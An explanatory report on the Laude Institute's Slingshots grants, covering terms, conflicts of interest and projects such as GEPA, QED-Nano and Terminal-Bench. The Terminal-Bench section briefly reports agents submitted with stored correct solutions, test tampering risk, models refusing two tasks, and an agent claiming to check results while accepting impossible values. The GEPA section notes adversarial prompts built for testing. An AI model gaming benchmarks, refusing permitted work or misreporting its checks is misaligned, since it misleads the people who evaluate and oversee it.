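# The Laude Institute's Slingshots program: fast grants for AI research projects

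## What Slingshots offers and what it asks in return

Slingshots is a grant program for computer science researchers, most of them working on artificial intelligence. The Laude Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco, launched it in June 2025. Each grant, called a Slingshot, can provide money, compute (processor time, mostly on the graphics chips that train and run AI models), engineers who join the research team, or advice. In return, the researchers release an artifact that other people can use: software, a dataset, a trained model, or a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems). The institute announced 42 Slingshots in three batches between November 2025 and June 2026.

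### From Spark to the Laude Institute

The program is modeled on the career of the institute's founder, Andy Konwinski. He began a PhD at UC Berkeley in 2007, and in his first year he worked with Matei Zaharia on Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data across many computers. They wrote a paper and contributed their improvements to Hadoop's public code. That research led to Apache Spark, another data-processing system, and Konwinski, Zaharia and others founded Databricks around it. SiliconANGLE's *Andy Konwinski, co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, launches $100M research institute* (2025) put the value of Databricks at $62 billion. Konwinski later co-founded Perplexity, an AI search engine. In *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now* (2025), he wrote that the lesson he drew from Spark was that "breakthrough ideas matter, but only if you ship them." Programmers use "ship"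 to mean releasing something that works to the people who will use it.

That text was the institute's launch letter, dated June 23, 2025. In it, Konwinski committed $100 million of his own money and introduced a board of computer scientists: David Patterson, a Turing Award winner who taught at Berkeley; Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; and Joelle Pineau, who had led AI research at Meta. He also announced Moonshots, a separate competition for much larger grants.

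The share of the $100 million that goes to Slingshots is unknown, but some of the other commitments are public. SiliconANGLE reported that a new AI systems lab at Berkeley would receive $3 million a year for five years. The Laude Institute's Moonshots page lists $4.1 million in seed grants and a promise to fund at least one lab at $10 million. The institute says its backers are individual technologists, with Konwinski's pledge as the anchor. The US National Science Foundation has since added $17.25 million in public money for Moonshots, which Bak-Coleman (2026) highlighted in the critical essay *Oh Laude-y!*.

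The institute legally consists of a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation, which serves as its operating arm. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns. Konwinski wanted one so that the institute could move quickly and pay competitively for talent. McKay writes in a trade report, *Databricks Co-founder Launches Laude Institute, Stakes His Own $100 Million*, that the launch letter included a promise to keep "any upside locked into research," but the letter on the institute's website contains no such promise.

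The Laude Institute's *Terms of service* (2025), which cover grant applications, are an agreement between the applicant and the company, "Laude Research Institute PBC."

### From application to support

An applicant creates an account on the institute's website and fills in a short form. In November 2025 the application page, the Laude Institute's *Slingshots*, had one question, "What would help you ship your research?", and a place to upload a document. The only guidance was to describe the work and what it needs, in more detail rather than less. The page had no budget template, page limit or deadline.

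According to the Laude Institute's *Privacy policy* (2025), the personal data in an application can include the applicant's papers, code repositories, degrees, awards and past employers. Reviewers therefore probably have more information than the short form suggests.

Braden Hancock, a research partner at the institute and co-founder of the AI company Snorkel AI, runs the program with support from Chris Rytting, one of the institute's co-founders. The Laude Institute's *Introducing Slingshots // ONE* (2025), which announced the first batch, says each collaboration starts with two questions: what the researchers are working on, and what they need to push it further. The institute accepts projects all year and promises resources immediately after selecting one, but that promise doesn't cover how long applicants wait for a decision.

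The support varies by team. The November 2025 list included quick cash, compute, engineers, product support and one-on-one advice. The Laude Institute's *Announcing Slingshots // THREE* (2026) added introductions and help with the infrastructure around the research. The engineers are the unusual part of the offer. The institute employs its own technical staff, and the recruiting section of its *Helping computer scientists ship real-world breakthroughs* describes their job as embedding with researchers to ship code and tools. A university group can usually write a paper without help, but it is less likely to have someone whose job is to package the code, write the documentation and answer strangers' bug reports, and a PhD student can't easily hire that person with a cash grant. None of the three announcements breaks the support down by project, so an outsider cannot tell which of the 42 teams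 got an engineer, or which got any cash.

The public announcement comes last. When the Laude Institute announced the second batch in February 2026, in *Announcing Slingshots // TWO* (2026), it had already been supporting those projects for several months. The projects in a batch therefore share an announcement date but need not have started together. The gaps between the three announcements were 112 and 119 days.

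One recipient's experience gives a rough idea of how long the Laude Institute takes to decide on an application. Jackson Clark and Yiming Su, PhD students at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, lead SREGym, a benchmark in the second batch. It tests whether AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, can diagnose and repair faults in a live cloud computing system. The university's article *Laude Institute selects SREGym for Slingshot program* (Adams, 2026) reports that Clark took a seminar on computing startups in fall 2025 and spoke about the project at a Laude Institute event during that year's NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held in December. Clark credited the seminar with "a pivotal role in encouraging and helping our application." If he applied after the seminar had begun, as the quotation suggests, the decision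 took a few months at most and may have taken far less.

The same account also suggests how some applicants reach the program. Brighten Godfrey, the professor who taught the seminar, is a research advisor to the Laude Institute. People evidently come to the program through personal connections as well as the open form. There is nothing improper in a teacher pointing good students toward a funder he knows, but students at a university without such an advisor have less guidance than Clark did.

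Applications still appear to be open. The June 2026 announcement ended with an invitation to apply and the usual statement that the program accepts projects year-round, and the institute's homepage still listed Slingshots among its resources in August.

### The one obligation

The institute has called Slingshots "no-strings-attached" from the start, but in November 2025 it acknowledged one condition. Every recipient pledged to get the work into the world "through an open-source project, startup, or other artifact." Software is open source when its code is public under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it.

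A team could have founded a company, kept all its code secret, sold access to the result and still met the literal terms of that pledge. No team in the first batch seems to have needed that freedom, since the same announcement described all of the batch's projects as shipping as open source.

In February 2026 the institute narrowed the wording, removing the mention of startups and requiring only that the work ship as open source. The June 2026 version was much the same: "The only constant is that the work ships open source."

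A researcher can still start a company under the narrower rule. Databricks built its business around Spark, which anyone may download and run. But the researcher gives up exclusivity, since a rival may also build on the published code. That matters little to a team that plans to sell hosting or support, but it probably rules out the grant for a team whose business would depend on a secret method or a trained model that nobody else can copy.

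The announcements do not specify a license, a release date, or a consequence for a team that never releases anything. The choice of license matters because some licenses let a company use the code in a closed product, while others require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes. It is also unclear how the rule applies to work that is only partly software. For example, the third batch includes a microfluidic chip, which handles tiny volumes of liquid and generates data on how proteins interact. Its makers could publish the design, the data or both. The terms of service contain no release clause. Recipients presumably sign a separate agreement, but the institute does not appear to have published one.

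In August 2026 the Laude Institute's homepage still described Slingshots as support for researchers "turning new research into startups or open source infrastructure," which is close to the November 2025 pledge. The February wording is the better guide to what a recipient owes, because it is explicitly a requirement, while the homepage line briefly describes whom the program is for. An applicant who has a company in mind would still do well to ask the institute.

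The narrower rule fits Konwinski's public arguments. In a 2026 interview with The Information, he urged academics to publish more of their work openly at a time when the leading AI companies disclose less of theirs, and gave "defend-democracy reasons" for why open research has to survive. This view may have prompted the change of wording, but that is a guess. The institute did not mention that the requirement was new when it announced it.

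### What is not public

The three announcements do not give the grant amounts, number of applications, selection criteria, decision times or who makes the final choice. SiliconANGLE called the grants small, which is the closest available indication of their size.

Other documents add little. Under the terms of service, applicants keep ownership of what they submit, applying guarantees them nothing, and the company's liability to an applicant is capped at $20. Adams's article on SREGym does not mention a sum. Tax filings might eventually help, because most US charities must file a public return each year that lists their larger grants to other organizations. No such return for the institute seems to be available yet, and when one is, it may not include the Slingshots grants. The institute has not explained which of its two parts pays them, and a public benefit corporation does not file that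 kind of public return.

For Moonshots, the institute did publish the size of every award, the number of proposals (125) and the names of the selection committee. A small program that decides quickly has some excuse for publishing less, since each disclosure adds paperwork. But the missing number of applications makes the results harder to judge. A Slingshot would be a much stronger signal of quality if the 42 projects were chosen from 6,000 applications than if they were chosen from 60.

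### Laude Ventures

Konwinski also has a venture capital fund, Laude Ventures, which buys shares in very young companies, mostly ones founded by researchers. Its partners are Konwinski, Andrew Krioukov and Pete Sonsini, an investor who had earlier backed Databricks and Perplexity. According to Best of AI's *They Teamed Up On Databricks And Perplexity* (2024), a summary of a Forbes article, the first fund closed at $150 million and aimed to back about 25 companies. SiliconANGLE called the fund "a kind of sister organization" to the institute.

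This raises the worry that philanthropic grants could end up helping a private fund find investments. An investor at this stage makes money by finding promising researchers before other investors do. A Slingshots application describes what a researcher is building and what the project lacks, and the embedded engineers and advisors then learn a great deal more. The program might also come to favor projects that could become companies over equally useful ones that could not.

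Konwinski's history of the fund gives some support to the worry. In *Laude Ventures*, he recalls an earlier, smaller fund that raised money from computer science PhDs and professors and invested it in others like them. One of those investors introduced him to Aravind Srinivas, with whom he later founded Perplexity, and another became its founding engineer. The fund finds companies by getting to know researchers early, and Konwinski wrote that he hoped to fund ten more like Databricks and Perplexity.

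Several people have ties to both the institute and Laude Ventures. Sonsini and Krioukov are founding advisors to the institute, and the launch letter lists them in that role without mentioning the fund they run with Konwinski. Patterson and Dean, two of the three board members named in the letter, are investors in Laude Ventures by Konwinski's account, and McKay reports that Patterson chairs the board. So the people best placed to keep the institute separate from the fund have money in the fund. The institute's recruiting page also invites candidates to join "our grant or investing teams," as if both belonged to the same organization.

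Neither the launch letter nor Konwinski's page on the fund sets out a rule for keeping the two apart, such as a temporary bar on investing in recipients or a requirement to disclose such investments. The nearest thing to a safeguard is a clause in the terms of service that lets the company use what applicants submit only to provide its services and improve them internally, unless it has written permission. On a plain reading, passing an application to Laude Ventures to help it pick investments would violate that clause without such permission. The clause does not cover what an advisor learns in conversation with a team. The open-source rule also helps because it lets every investor inspect the work, although the fund's partners may still hear of it first.

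None of the published terms gives the institute or the fund a share in a recipient's company. It is harder to tell whether any recipient has taken the fund's money since receiving a Slingshot. The holdings listed in Fundable's database entry *Luder Ventures*, where the fund's name is misspelled, include LM Arena, Tensormesh, Arcade.dev and Voio, none of which is a Slingshots project. The list is partial, and a project that became a company under a new name would be hard to spot in it. The program and the fund's holdings have at least one person in common, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who is on two of the projects in the first batch and co-founded LM Arena. That company existed before the institute announced the batch, so it is not an example of a grant leading to an investment.

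## What has been funded, and for whom

The Laude Institute announced 15 Slingshots in November 2025, 14 in February 2026 and 13 in June 2026. At that pace, a fourth batch would have come in October, but none appears to have been announced by early December. The announcements don't categorize the projects, so the table below groups them based on the one-sentence descriptions given there. A few projects would fit in more than one row.

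| Kind | November 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring AI systems | 7: Terminal-Bench, ARC-AGI-3, CodeClash, UQ, FormulaCode, BizBench, StringSight | 6: Harbor, SREGym, Intelligence-Per-Watt, energy measurement at Michigan, Continual Learning Benchmark, a study of agents in commercial use | 2: Frontier-CS, Terminal-Bench-Science | 15 |
| Training, tuning or designing models | 5: DSPy, GEPA, two reinforcement learning frameworks from Berkeley, coding agents for laptops | 5: QED-Nano, training for terminal agents, a model that predicts a computer user's next action, two tools for tuning DSPy-style systems | 5: a new training method for generative models, a model design with lasting memory, a continual learning framework, World Mechanics, a neural operating system | 15 |
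| Running models and handling data | 1: SGLang | 3: Recursive Language Models, faster data analysis, Open Inference | 3: OpenJarvis, low-storage document search, an execution engine for agents | 7 |
| Tools for a particular field or task | 2: a biomedical research agent, a self-improving AI scientist | 0 | 3: a writing tool, the PIPET protein chip, turning expert knowledge into formal logic | 5 |

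Almost half of the projects in the first batch measure AI in some way. CodeClash has models maintain competing codebases over several rounds. UQ uses questions nobody has answered yet, FormulaCode tests whether agents can optimize the code of real programs, and BizBench covers office work. StringSight searches records of what a model did for patterns in its behavior, rather than serving as a benchmark.

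The second batch added projects on energy use and continual learning, in which a system keeps improving after its initial training. Intelligence-Per-Watt, for example, combines a model's capability and energy use into a single measure. Only two of the 13 new projects in the June 2026 batch were evaluations. That batch had a greater focus on local inference, or running a model on the user's own device instead of a company's servers, and included the program's first laboratory biology project. The Laude Institute attributed the interest in local inference to the rising price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge for their models.

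Some of the newer projects continue older ones. OpenJarvis, which runs AI agents on a personal device and uses outside servers only when necessary, comes from four of the five researchers behind Intelligence-Per-Watt. Terminal-Bench led to Harbor and then to Terminal-Bench-Science.

Stanford or Berkeley is among the listed institutions for 24 of the 42 projects. Their share was about the same in the first batch (nine of 15) and the third (eight of 13), although the third batch added Cornell, Harvard and four Canadian institutions.

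### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI, begun in 2019, is a series of benchmarks that test how well AI systems learn something new. In the first two versions, the solver saw a few pairs of colored grids and had to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaced these puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, because the foundation wants to test reasoning rather than acquired knowledge.

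The score depends on how many moves an AI system makes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Only moves that affect the game count, so time spent thinking does not lower the score. A system that tries everything until something works will score badly even if it finishes. The foundation ran programs that made as many as a million random moves, to check that luck alone could not win any level after the first.

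In November 2025 the institute summed up the benchmark as "Humans can do it, AI cannot." The foundation's own tests supported that: people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. Unlike the human figure, the AI score also penalizes wasted moves, so an AI system could complete some levels clumsily and still score almost nothing on them. The AI figure is also about nine months old, and companies have released much stronger models since.

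High scores on the older ARC puzzles may partly reflect training on similar puzzles, a weakness that could affect any benchmark in the portfolio. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the grids as numbers without explaining which number stood for which color. The model still named the right colors in its reasoning, probably because its training data included many ARC puzzles. The foundation concluded that private test sets now have to differ markedly from anything public.

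### GEPA

GEPA improves prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. A common alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make success more likely. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argued in *GEPA* that reinforcement learning wastes information by reducing each attempt to a score, because an attempt also leaves a readable record of the model's reasoning, its searches and any error messages.

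GEPA starts with a simple prompt and tries it on a handful of tasks. A language model reads the prompt, the records of those attempts, the scores and any written feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set. GEPA repeats this cycle, without changing the model's weights, until it reaches its limit on attempts.

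One of the test systems had to answer questions by searching for two documents in turn. Its original prompt for the second search was only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first document. GEPA's version included instructions to look for what the first search had missed and to avoid rephrasing the question. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

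A method that always revises the best prompt so far can get stuck refining one idea. GEPA therefore keeps prompts that do best on at least one example, even if their average is mediocre, and chooses among them at random, favoring those that do best on more examples. In a comparison on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the top prompt.

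Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, on six tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B. GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. The GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights, but the researchers report a similar result from training the whole model.

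GEPA's margin varied widely around the average. It won by 19 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, but by only 0.7 on one set of math problems. It lost by 32 to 38 on the 2025 AIME, a math competition with 30 problems, a gap of about two problems. The results are a good reason to try GEPA first when attempts are expensive, but they are too mixed to show that rewriting prompts can generally replace training.

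### QED-Nano

QED-Nano is a small language model that writes proofs for problems like those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. It has 4 billion parameters, while the largest open model in the paper's comparison has 685 billion. Companies had already built systems that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, but they disclosed little about how they trained them. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) wanted to see how close a small model could get to that level with a fully public method. They released the model, the training data and the code.

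They began by training an existing 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 proofs written by the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Math-V2. They kept the incorrect proofs because they thought even these might teach the model something about how to write one. The training roughly doubled the model's score on one proof benchmark but also made its output ramble, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

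The team then trained QED-Nano with reinforcement learning. Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, so the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, with up to seven points and credit for partial progress. A smaller model used the scheme to grade 16 attempts at each problem. During this training, QED-Nano also learned to reason in rounds, starting each new round from a summary of its progress.

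The scores below are percentages. The first two benchmarks grade whole proofs, and the third checks only final answers.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4-billion-parameter model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| QED-Nano | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with extra software | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

The extra software has QED-Nano write several attempts in parallel and then build on summaries of them. This process uses about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt. In its February 2026 announcement, the Laude Institute wrote that the model "can match Gemini 3 Pro" on Olympiad proofs at a third of the cost. That is generous, because QED-Nano comes close on only one of the two proof benchmarks, and only with the extra software. On its own, it trails by almost 19 points. Qu and colleagues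 claimed only that it "approaches" Gemini's performance and costs at least three times less to run.

Gemini 3 Pro also graded the proofs in these tests, including its own. A team member checked a sample by hand and agreed with most of the grades, though the grading was occasionally a little lenient. Regardless of the grading, other researchers can now repeat and modify the whole process, which is the more useful result.

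### What the grants changed

Slingshots' contribution to any of these three projects is hard to determine. Agrawal and colleagues first posted the GEPA paper in July 2025, a month after the institute launched and four months before it announced the first batch, so most of the research must have come before any grant. Support could still have helped turn the method into software that other people use.

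The timing is better for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's January technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes the previous six months as focused on developing the new benchmark, and the November announcement fell within that period. But the foundation probably had the means to build ARC-AGI-3 without the grant, since it had offered more than $1 million in prizes in 2024 and its 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams.

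Several other projects were well known before the first batch. Omar Khattab and colleagues had published DSPy, a framework for building software out of calls to language models, by 2024. SGLang, which runs models efficiently for large numbers of users, was already in heavy commercial use. Another program of open-source AI grants has supported both SGLang and the ARC Prize. These projects' success is therefore weak evidence that the Slingshots grants made a difference, since a funder can assemble an impressive list just by choosing projects that are already doing well.

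Such grants could still be useful, since popular open-source software needs maintenance. Whether they were depends on what the maintainers did with the help, which is not public.

The QED-Nano paper contains one of the few public acknowledgments of the program by its recipients. Amrith Setlur and Aviral Kumar of Carnegie Mellon, the two researchers named in the Slingshots announcement, thank the program for "support and feedback," without saying what the support was, and thank Hancock and Konwinski for discussions. The Slingshot was one of several contributions to the work, which was done by eight people at four organizations. Setlur, Kumar and their Carnegie Mellon colleagues credit a university computing center and two outside computing programs with providing graphics chips for some of the experiments, and the full team thanks Google for free use of Gemini.

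Less established projects, such as BizBench and World Mechanics, would make a better test. If one of them becomes widely used, and its team can show that Slingshots provided an engineer or compute it could not have found elsewhere, that would be much stronger evidence than SGLang's continued success.

### Recipients with ties to the institute

Konwinski's launch letter named the institute's staff, three board members and 20 research advisors. Of the 42 projects, 15 have at least one of these people on their team.

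| Batch | Projects with a tie | Which projects, and who |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 7 of 15 | Terminal-Bench (Konwinski, Alex Shaw, Ludwig Schmidt); CodeClash (Schmidt); UQ (Yejin Choi); StringSight (Trevor Darrell); GEPA (Matei Zaharia); two Berkeley reinforcement learning frameworks (Ion Stoica on both, Zaharia on one) |
| February 2026 | 5 of 14 | Harbor (Konwinski, Shaw, Schmidt); training for terminal agents (Shaw, Schmidt, Alex Dimakis); Intelligence-Per-Watt (John Hennessy); Continual Learning Benchmark (Zaharia); study of agents in commercial use (Zaharia) |
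| June 2026 | 3 of 13 | Low-storage document search (Zaharia); continual learning framework (Darrell); Terminal-Bench-Science (Shaw, Schmidt, Dimakis, Sanmi Koyejo) |

Four of the 15 involve the institute's own staff: Terminal-Bench, Harbor, Terminal-Bench-Science and the training project for terminal agents. The only institution listed for Harbor is the Laude Institute. These four look more like in-house or joint projects than grants to outsiders, so they are probably not good evidence of how open the program is to strangers. The other 11 are connected to the institute through an advisor.

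The ties in those 11 projects may be innocent, because the field is small and the institute recruited its advisors from the laboratories most likely to produce this kind of work. Zaharia and Stoica help lead a large group at Berkeley, and professors in their position appear as senior co-authors on many projects their students started. An advisor on the list need not have chosen the project or received any money. The share of projects with a tie has also fallen with each batch, from 47% to 36% to 23%.

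The count excludes looser connections, such as the one to SREGym, whose leaders applied with help from a seminar that an advisor taught. It also excludes people who took on a role after the launch, such as Diyi Yang, a Stanford professor on three Slingshots who sat on the Moonshots selection committee that Bak-Coleman criticized.

To tell whether the overlap comes from favoritism or from a small field, an outsider would need to know how often applicants with and without ties succeeded, and whether advisors stayed out of decisions about their own projects. The institute has published neither. The overlap is high enough that a rule on when advisors must recuse themselves would be worth publishing.

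### The portfolio and AI safety

The institute does not present Slingshots as funding for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The word "safety" does not appear in any of the three announcements or in the institute's summary of its mission. Konwinski mentioned minimizing AI's risks in his launch letter, but in a passage about the origins of Moonshots.

Some of the projects are still useful for safety. StringSight could help developers notice when a model starts behaving in unintended ways. Open Inference collects real conversations with models, partly to find out how the models fail. GEPA can also run in reverse, searching for harmless-looking prompts that make a model do worse. Agrawal and colleagues found one that added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions for a set of math problems. It cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini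 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. Developers can use such prompts to test a model before releasing it.

Other projects mainly make AI more capable. The clearest case is the self-improving AI scientist from Stanford, which trains language models to propose research ideas, carry them out and learn from the results. Many safety researchers are especially worried about this kind of work, because AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to find and fix problems. The reinforcement learning frameworks and the training project for terminal agents also make it easier to build stronger agents, and the open-source rule makes them available to everyone, including careless developers.

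A good evaluation shows regulators and the public what a system can do, and it also gives developers a target to train toward. The institute described Harbor as a framework for "measuring and improving agent performance."

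## Terminal-Bench, the program's model case

Terminal-Bench measures how well AI agents work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It was the first Slingshot, and the Laude Institute says the project helped it design the program. Its developers have also described in some detail who did what, which is rare among the 42 projects.

### How Stanford and Laude built it

The project began with Mike Merrill, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and his supervisor, Ludwig Schmidt. In late 2024, most attempts to have language models operate a computer had the model look at images of the screen, move a cursor and click on menus. In Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*, an interview from November 2025, Merrill recalled that these systems made flashy demonstrations but soon failed. Language models were much better at writing code, so he and Schmidt wanted to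 promote the terminal, where everything is text, and a benchmark seemed a good place to start. Through earlier connections they met Konwinski, who introduced them to Alex Shaw, an engineer at the institute who had worked at Google.

Shaw had just spent three months on the K Prize, a $1 million contest named after Konwinski. It used new problems in the style of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model fixes reported faults in open-source Python programs. Shaw came to think that the format could be much more general, because almost any computer task could be posed with an instruction, a simulated computer and a test script.

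Merrill and Shaw led the project. Merrill found many of the first contributors among the students who emailed Schmidt asking to work with him. For a time, Merrill spoke to two or three of them a day and offered to make each a co-author of the paper if they wrote three tasks.

Konwinski pushed the team to talk to users. Shaw and Merrill thought they needed a lot of tasks before releasing anything, but Konwinski told them that 20 might do and that the bigger question was whether people could adopt the benchmark. The agent developers they then consulted wanted to know how to test their agents with the tools those agents already had, and did not ask for more tasks. The team therefore let users install an agent directly inside the test environment. This ruled out some tasks, such as those without an internet connection, because the agent has to reach its language model. But developers could get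 a score without rewriting anything, which Merrill considered a major reason for the benchmark's spread.

This is the most specific public evidence that the institute changed the course of a project, but it is stronger evidence for embedded engineering and close advice than for quick cash. Shaw cited $20,000 to a PhD student as an example of the institute's small grants, a more exact figure than any in the Slingshots announcements. That amount would not pay an experienced engineer for long. Few recipients can expect to have the founder as an advisor and one of his employees as a co-lead. Merrill and Schmidt might also have built some version of the benchmark without the institute, since they had the idea and willing students.

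The interview was a friendly one. Snorkel AI, which Hancock co-founded, sells data for training and testing AI and contributed tasks to the benchmark.

### How a task works

Each task has an instruction, a container, a solution and a set of tests. The container is a simulated computer with the necessary files and software. A person writes the solution to show that the task is possible, and the agent does not see it. The agent works in the container until it finishes or runs out of time, and the tests then check the container's final state.

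Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reproduces a task in which an agent must train a fastText model, a simple text classifier, on a folder of Yelp reviews and save it to a specified location. The file must be smaller than 150 megabytes, and the model must reach at least 62% accuracy on reviews that the agent has not seen. The agent can choose how to meet these requirements, but it must pass every test, so it gets no credit for an accurate model if the file is 160 megabytes.

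A score is the percentage of tasks solved. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, each score measures a language model combined with a particular agent program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The Terminal-Bench team also wrote a simple agent, Terminus, as a neutral way to compare models. Its only tool is a terminal to which it sends keystrokes.

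In one of the 80 tasks in the first release, Terminus had to fit two peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of light intensity. The data file didn't use the usual units, so the agent looked for the peaks in the wrong places. It wrote that it was checking its results, then accepted impossible values, including negative heights.

The time limit is a known weakness, because an agent on slow hardware can fail a task it would otherwise have finished. A limit on steps would be fairer, but Merrill said there was no good way to count steps across agents that work so differently.

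### The 126-day claim

When the Laude Institute announced the first batch, it wrote that Terminal-Bench had gone "from idea to industry-standard evaluation" in 126 days. It did not say when the 126 days began or ended.

Terminal-Bench's code repository was created on January 17, 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The project's *News* page dates the first release to May 19, about four months later. Anthropic launched Claude 4 on May 22 and included Terminal-Bench among the benchmarks in its model card, the document that describes a new model and its test results. Merrill and Shaw (2025) celebrated the news the next day in *Terminal-Bench on the Claude 4 Model Card*.

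The number therefore seems to measure the time from an empty repository to a blog post about one company's use of the benchmark. That is still very fast for academic work, but the idea was older than the repository, since Merrill traced it to about a year before the November interview. "Industry-standard" was also premature in May, when Terminal-Bench was one of seven benchmarks on one company's card. The description was fairer by November, when Merrill and Shaw (2025) wrote in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that virtually every leading AI company had used the benchmark. Vals AI, which tests AI models, says it runs Terminal-Bench partly because model developers increasingly use it.

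The institute also presented the 126 days as an example of what becoming a Slingshot can do. But the benchmark came out a month before the program launched, so the case cannot show that applying for or winning a Slingshot speeds up a project.

### Rising scores and faulty tasks

The table below gives the best scores for each version, from the project's leaderboards and interviews, Vals AI, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page.

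| Version | Released | Tasks | Best score around release | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 43.2% | — |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 40–45% | 75–80% (March 2026) |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83.4% | 87.6% (October 2026) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34.4% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 53.9% | 64.8% (October 2026) |

The team replaced the first set of tasks with version 2.0 after less than six months, partly to keep the benchmark difficult as models improved and partly because some of the original tasks were poor. One required the agent to download a video from YouTube, which kept changing its defenses against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Another was a trivial exercise that the team had included only for debugging. Merrill and Shaw inspected every task in the new version by hand. They badly wanted 100 tasks but kept only the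 89 that met their standard.

The best scores nearly doubled within five months. Shaw said in a March interview, Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #1* (2026), that the speed had surprised him. Vals AI later stopped running version 2.0 on new models because scores were too high to distinguish the best systems.

Shaw thought the models really had improved at this kind of task, but a score of 80% did not match his own experience of coding with Claude Code. The agent still made programs needlessly complex and had trouble building on its own earlier work. He concluded that 89 tasks could cover only a small part of programming.

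Some high scores may also reflect cheating. The team makes all leaderboard submissions public, and a contributor once caught an agent that came with records of correct solutions. Shaw acknowledged that nobody can tell from a submission whether a developer has trained a model on the published solutions.

The hand inspection had missed many faults. In November 2025, Merrill said with "a high degree of certainty" that a perfect agent could score close to 100%. Six months later, Buchanan, Linderman and Re reported faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, or 31%, in *Benchmarks as Software*. Terminal-Bench (2026) released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. In nine of them, outside software or websites had changed since the team built the task. Eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. In one, for example,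 the instructions specified a PostgreSQL database query, but the tests required Spark SQL.

The repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the order of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues tested. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The faulty version therefore ranked the agents reasonably well but was a poor measure of how many tasks they could do.

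The choice of agent program can matter more than the faults. Buchanan and colleagues found that replacing Codex with Terminus 2, with the same OpenAI model, lowered accuracy by as much as 29.9 points. The gap closed when they allowed more time, so Terminus 2 was slower rather than less capable. Testers can also get different scores for the same model and agent program. On version 2.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Codex scored 83.4% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard but 57.3% in Vals AI's tests, where the model did much better with Terminus 2. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, but it is a good reason to ignore gaps of a few points between companies' reported scores.

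### Versioning a benchmark like software

Version 3.0 was a new set of tasks, some of which need graphics chips or several connected containers. Agents now produce a wider range of work, including mathematical proofs, musical scores and engineering models. The Terminal-Bench team had aimed for 100 tasks and a best score of at most 30%, and narrowly missed the score target. The team first released this version as Frontier-Bench, but the project's community voted to change the name, according to Revelo's *Frontier-Bench is now Terminal Bench 3.0*.

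The models' scores spread out again on the harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0.

Version 4.0 came out about a month later with no new tasks. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks: two that the latest models always solved, two that models refused to attempt, two whose solutions were public, and two with unresolved technical problems. It also fixed 19 others and raised the time limit to eight hours for every task.

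The jump from 3.0 to 4.0 follows semantic versioning. The team changes the first number when testers have to run their agents again, for example because it has added a task or changed a time limit. It changes the second when only the grading was wrong, so testers can regrade the saved work. It changes the third when existing results remain valid, as with a correction to the documentation. This system helps testers avoid unnecessary reruns, which can be expensive. A full run of Fable 5 on version 4.0 cost about $7,300. Regrading is possible because, since version 3.0, the tests have run in a separate container on a saved copy of the agent's work. That also makes it harder for an agent to pass by tampering with the tests.

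The team argues that every complex benchmark contains bugs and that maintaining one is better than repeatedly starting over. The record of version 2.0 supports this. But a score means little without its version number. Fable 5 solved 33.8% of the tasks in version 3.0 and 44.5% in version 4.0, so some of the apparent progress since July comes from changes to the benchmark rather than better models.

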